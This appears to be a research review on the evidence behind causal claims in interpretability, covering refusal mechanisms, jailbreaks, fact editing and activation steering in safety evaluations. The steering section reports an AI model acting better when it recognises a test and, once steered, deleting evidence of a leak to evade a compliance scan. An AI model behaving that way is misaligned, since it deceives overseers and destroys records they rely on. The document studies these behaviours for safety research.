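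To change a calculation everywhere, we first have to find every place where it occurs. Soares and Fallenstein note that this is hard for agents. An opponent might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or copy the agent's choice 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. A network may also contain near-copies of a calculation. The backup heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name, as the main heads do, but respond differently when a researcher ablates part of the network. The weights don't determine whether "if the model had not copied the name" covers the backup heads too.

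Provable equivalence is too loose a test for whether something is another instance of the same calculation. Suppose we add the term 1000·(h1 − x1) to the toy network's output. Since h1 always equals x1, the term is always zero, and the new program provably returns the same output as the old one for every input. But if we set h1 to 0 on input 10, the new program outputs −999 instead of 1. By replacing 1,000 with another number, we could get almost any output we liked. So "everywhere this calculation occurs" has a definite meaning only for a program written in a particular way, and even then someone has to decide which of its steps count as the same calculation.

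## What each kind of evidence supports

Once researchers have specified exactly what they changed, rerunning the network shows what the edited version returns. Papers and safety reports usually make broader claims, such as which circuit is behind a behaviour or how a model would act outside a test. The table lists five common kinds of claim, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Usual gap |
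|---|---|---|
| This edit changes the output on these prompts | Reruns of the prompts with and without the edit | Readers extend the result to other prompts and replacement values |
| This component carries the information | A classifier that reads the information from the component on new prompts | The network may not use it |
| This circuit produces the behaviour | Edits to the circuit and to everything outside it, in both directions | Another circuit may do as well, or a redundant cause may stay hidden |
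| The model uses this concept | Edits that change only the concept and have the predicted effects, plus correct predictions about unedited runs | The edit changes something else too, or works through an unreachable state |
| The model would behave this way in new situations | Tests in such situations, or good reason to think the same mechanism operates there | The situations that matter differ from the tested prompts |

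The order is only rough, because a component can carry information without affecting the output. If we added an activation h3 = x2 to the toy network with no outgoing connections, a classifier could recover the second digit from h3 perfectly, but no edit to h3 would change the output.

A claim can also hold at one level and fail at a higher one. The circuit y = h1 + h2 reproduces the toy network's output on its four usual inputs, but not on (1, −1).

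### Refusal on three rungs

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state three things with any such claim. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of edits that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. Their analogy is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will.

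Their main example is a language model that refuses some requests, and it has a version for each rung of Pearl's ladder.

**Association.** Researchers label prompts by whether the model refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0), and train a classifier to predict this label from a layer's activations, h. The estimand is whether knowing h changes the probability of refusal, i.e. whether p(y | h) ≠ p(y). If the classifier works, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both h and the refusal, and the classifier would work just as well.

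**Intervention.** Researchers replace h with a fixed value h̃ and compare p(y | do(h = h̃)) with the ordinary rate p(y). A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that they have found the only refusal mechanism, because edits elsewhere might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

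**Counterfactual** evidence concerns one prompt, x0, on which a jailbreak succeeded. Researchers look for a value h̃ that would have made the model refuse x0. If they find one, they can say that this edit would have caused a refusal on this run, but they need further assumptions to extend the claim to other prompts.

A rerun can confirm that a proposed h̃ makes the model refuse, but this may reveal little about why the jailbreak worked, because many different activations would cause a refusal. It is more useful to record h on the same request without the jailbreak and patch it in. If the model then refuses, the jailbreak worked at least partly through its effect on that layer.

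If steering a model by adding a vector to its activations reliably produces refusals, researchers have what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. To claim that the model has an internal variable for refusal, the researchers would also need to show that the vector works on other kinds of prompts, doesn't affect other concepts and combines with other edits as expected.

### How papers word their claims

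Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned a rung to each method and a rung to the wording of each claim. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. This share averaged 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers, which tend to report how well a tool performs instead of what happens inside the model.

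These figures depend heavily on the coding rules. The study counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a classifier can read something from the activations. It also counts "necessary" as claiming more than ablation shows, although an ablation can show whether a component is necessary for a given prompt and replacement value. Seven language models repeated the classification and agreed moderately about the wording (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The share of mismatched claims falls to 47% if we excuse claims whose only mismatch is a conventional phrase such as "the circuit". The study is better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that the field's findings are wrong.

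"Represents" is ambiguous because it can mean that a classifier can extract a property from the model or that the model's performance depends on that property. According to Elazar and colleagues, whose work Joshi and colleagues cite, how easily a property can be extracted doesn't correlate with how much performance depends on it. "Faithful" is also ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Most claims about algorithms need explanatory faithfulness, but this definition doesn't specify how freely one may translate activations into steps.

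### Certified averages

Even the weakest claim in the table requires some inference if "these prompts" means a larger population from which researchers tested a sample. In a July 2026 paper, Asiaee offers a statistical method for this inference, called certified interventional fidelity. The researcher first specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, such as the recovery in a patching experiment or whether a network and a proposed algorithm agree. The method then gives an interval for the average score over the whole population.

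If researchers fix the number of tests, n, in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.03. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which invalidates this guarantee. A version that allows for stopping at any time widens the margin to about 0.07.

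Asiaee reduces the margin again with a method based on betting. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets before every test on whether the score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. We can therefore discard every m for which the gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the margin after 2,000 tests to about 0.005.

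The guarantee applies only to the declared interventions, so whether a simplified network counts as faithful depends on which interventions those are. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer, then swapped activations between images in both versions and compared their predictions. When each remaining activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two versions agreed 99% of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. They agreed only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

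On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads all recovered about 96–97% of the original behaviour. Asiaee could certify at least 90% recovery after 110 samples for the smallest circuit and 102 for the largest. These results are precise, but they don't identify which set of heads is the circuit. Researchers who test many candidates and report the best also need a stricter threshold, such as the simple correction of dividing δ by 144 when testing all 144 heads.

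Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification, which is the question of whether an explanation captures the causal structure. Algorithm C, the contrived one that matched the toy network on all 16 interchanges, would get as good a certificate as algorithm B. A high average can also hide rare failures, since 99% agreement still allows one failure in every hundred cases, and those may be the cases that matter.

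### Finding a fact and changing it

The best-known mismatch between claim and evidence in this field concerns the claim that the best place to change a fact is where causal tracing finds it. This seemed to follow from work by Meng and colleagues. Their causal tracing suggested that GPT models recall facts mainly in certain MLP layers, and their editing method, ROME, replaces a fact by changing the weights of one such layer.

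Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no relation between the layers where tracing had the largest effect for a given fact and the layers where edits to that fact worked best. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. When they varied the task, for example by erasing or amplifying facts, tracing helped predict success in only one version, and even there the choice of layer was the better predictor.

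Tracing and editing have different estimands, in the terms of Joshi and colleagues. Tracing measures how far restoring one activation brings back the original answer. Editing measures whether new weights can override that answer, which may be possible even in layers that had little to do with producing it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda connected this to the dormant pathways they had described. A ROME-style weight edit can have nearly the same effect as a patch along one direction in an MLP, and such directions can exist in layers that don't normally supply the fact.

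Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, optimised edits to make a model more truthful and found that edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that its location is special. But Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location can affect how robust an edit is. They restricted training to the components that look up a fact, which they had identified from the intermediate steps of recall. These edits held up better when the format of the question changed, and were harder to undo by retraining, than edits to components chosen for their effect on the output.

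### Steering as safety evidence

Developers now edit a model's internal representations when they assess whether it is safe to release. One reason is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in normal use. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

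Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes an experiment on 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered the model away from these vectors at every token and measured how often it did something misaligned, such as deleting evidence.

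| Test | Unedited model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave unnoticed (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete evidence of the leak during a maintenance window without leaving a log. The unedited model refused to delete the files, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from a vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted them.

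Anthropic concludes that the model's "propensity to avoid misaligned behavior is partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". The experiment clearly supports the weakest version of this claim, that steering against some of these vectors causes misaligned actions in some tests. Steering against ten random features caused none, so a strong disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. That control is less convincing for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers matched the random features in size only to the other features. One of these four vectors produced the file-deletion example.

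It is less certain that the vectors represent awareness of being tested. Anthropic can't rule out that they also contain something related to ethical behaviour, though it considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the example above, the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for misaligned behaviour in runs without steering.

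To see whether the features matter without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four of the features predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. This weak prediction fits the word "partially". Many steering studies lack this kind of evidence from unedited runs.

None of this evidence shows how often the model would misbehave in real use. The 8% rate under steering could be too low for that if the model still recognised some of the tests, or too high if steering damaged its judgement. The counterfactual "if the model had not believed this was a test" can also mean several things. Steering tests only one of them, and giving the unedited model a scenario it has no reason to doubt tests another. Anthropic says that more realistic tests are needed. The results on financial crimes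 are some evidence of this kind, since the unedited model seldom mentioned a test there and still took no misaligned actions.

Researchers could check steering on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently in evaluations. Researchers could compare such a model's steered behaviour with its ordinary behaviour outside evaluations.

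Later system cards contain similar claims. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". These claims need separate evidence because the first is about what information the model carries and the second is about how that information affects its behavior.

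The system card for Claude Mythos Preview combines both kinds of evidence. It describes "functional emotions" as internal representations of emotion concepts that causally influence behaviour. Researchers derived a direction for each emotion from stories about characters who feel it. Steering along these directions shifts the model's preferences and behaviour as one would expect from the emotion, and activations along them correlate with behaviour when the model runs without steering.

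This is good evidence that the directions can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that a high reading for sadness caused any particular response. To test that, researchers would have to rerun the response with the reading lowered. Anthropic also warns that the directions apply to any character in the text, so the reading may reflect the user's sadness or a fictional character's. Anthropic does not treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

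### When a useful edit is enough

Many researchers would reply that an edit can be useful even if no one has interpreted it correctly. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, then judge methods by their results on these tasks. Internal measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, are poor substitutes.

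Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task is evidence about the goal only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the task but fail at the goal. They mention classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which did worse when the data changed. In their view, we can predict when a method will stop working only if we know which internal variable it has found.

The objection is right about prediction, but we can often test a method directly. Suppose a company uses a classifier on a model's activations to flag conversations for human review. If the company checks a random sample of new conversations every week, it will notice a drop in accuracy without knowing what the classifier responds to. Knowing that might help the company repair the classifier, but isn't needed to decide whether to keep using it. Similarly, someone who steers a model to write more politely can read the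 output to see whether it worked. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve, and their play tested whether the concepts were useful.

How much interpretation is needed also depends on how precise the edit has to be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only coordinates in which a straight boundary separates the classes, so many descriptions of the activations will do. Steering requires identifying the right group of dimensions for a concept. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within that group, because the edit would otherwise change related facts too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about explanations in general, which can be rougher for steering a model than for giving a guarantee about it.

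The pragmatic approach is weakest where researchers can't run the decisive test in advance. An edit that blocks every known jailbreak may fail against a new one. An edit that stops a model from stating a dangerous fact on 1,000 prompts may have left the fact intact and changed only how the model retrieves it on those prompts. And if a model can tell tests from ordinary use, good results on more tests of the same kind don't show how it will behave when it isn't being tested. Researchers then need some explanation of why the edit works, and evidence that the same mechanism operates in the cases they can't test.

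Even a correct account of the network may not be enough to predict what a product built on it will do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability explains a model's output probabilities, whereas the system people use may also sample tokens, call other software and run several models together. An edit that reliably changes one forward pass can still have an unexpected effect after a thousand passes.
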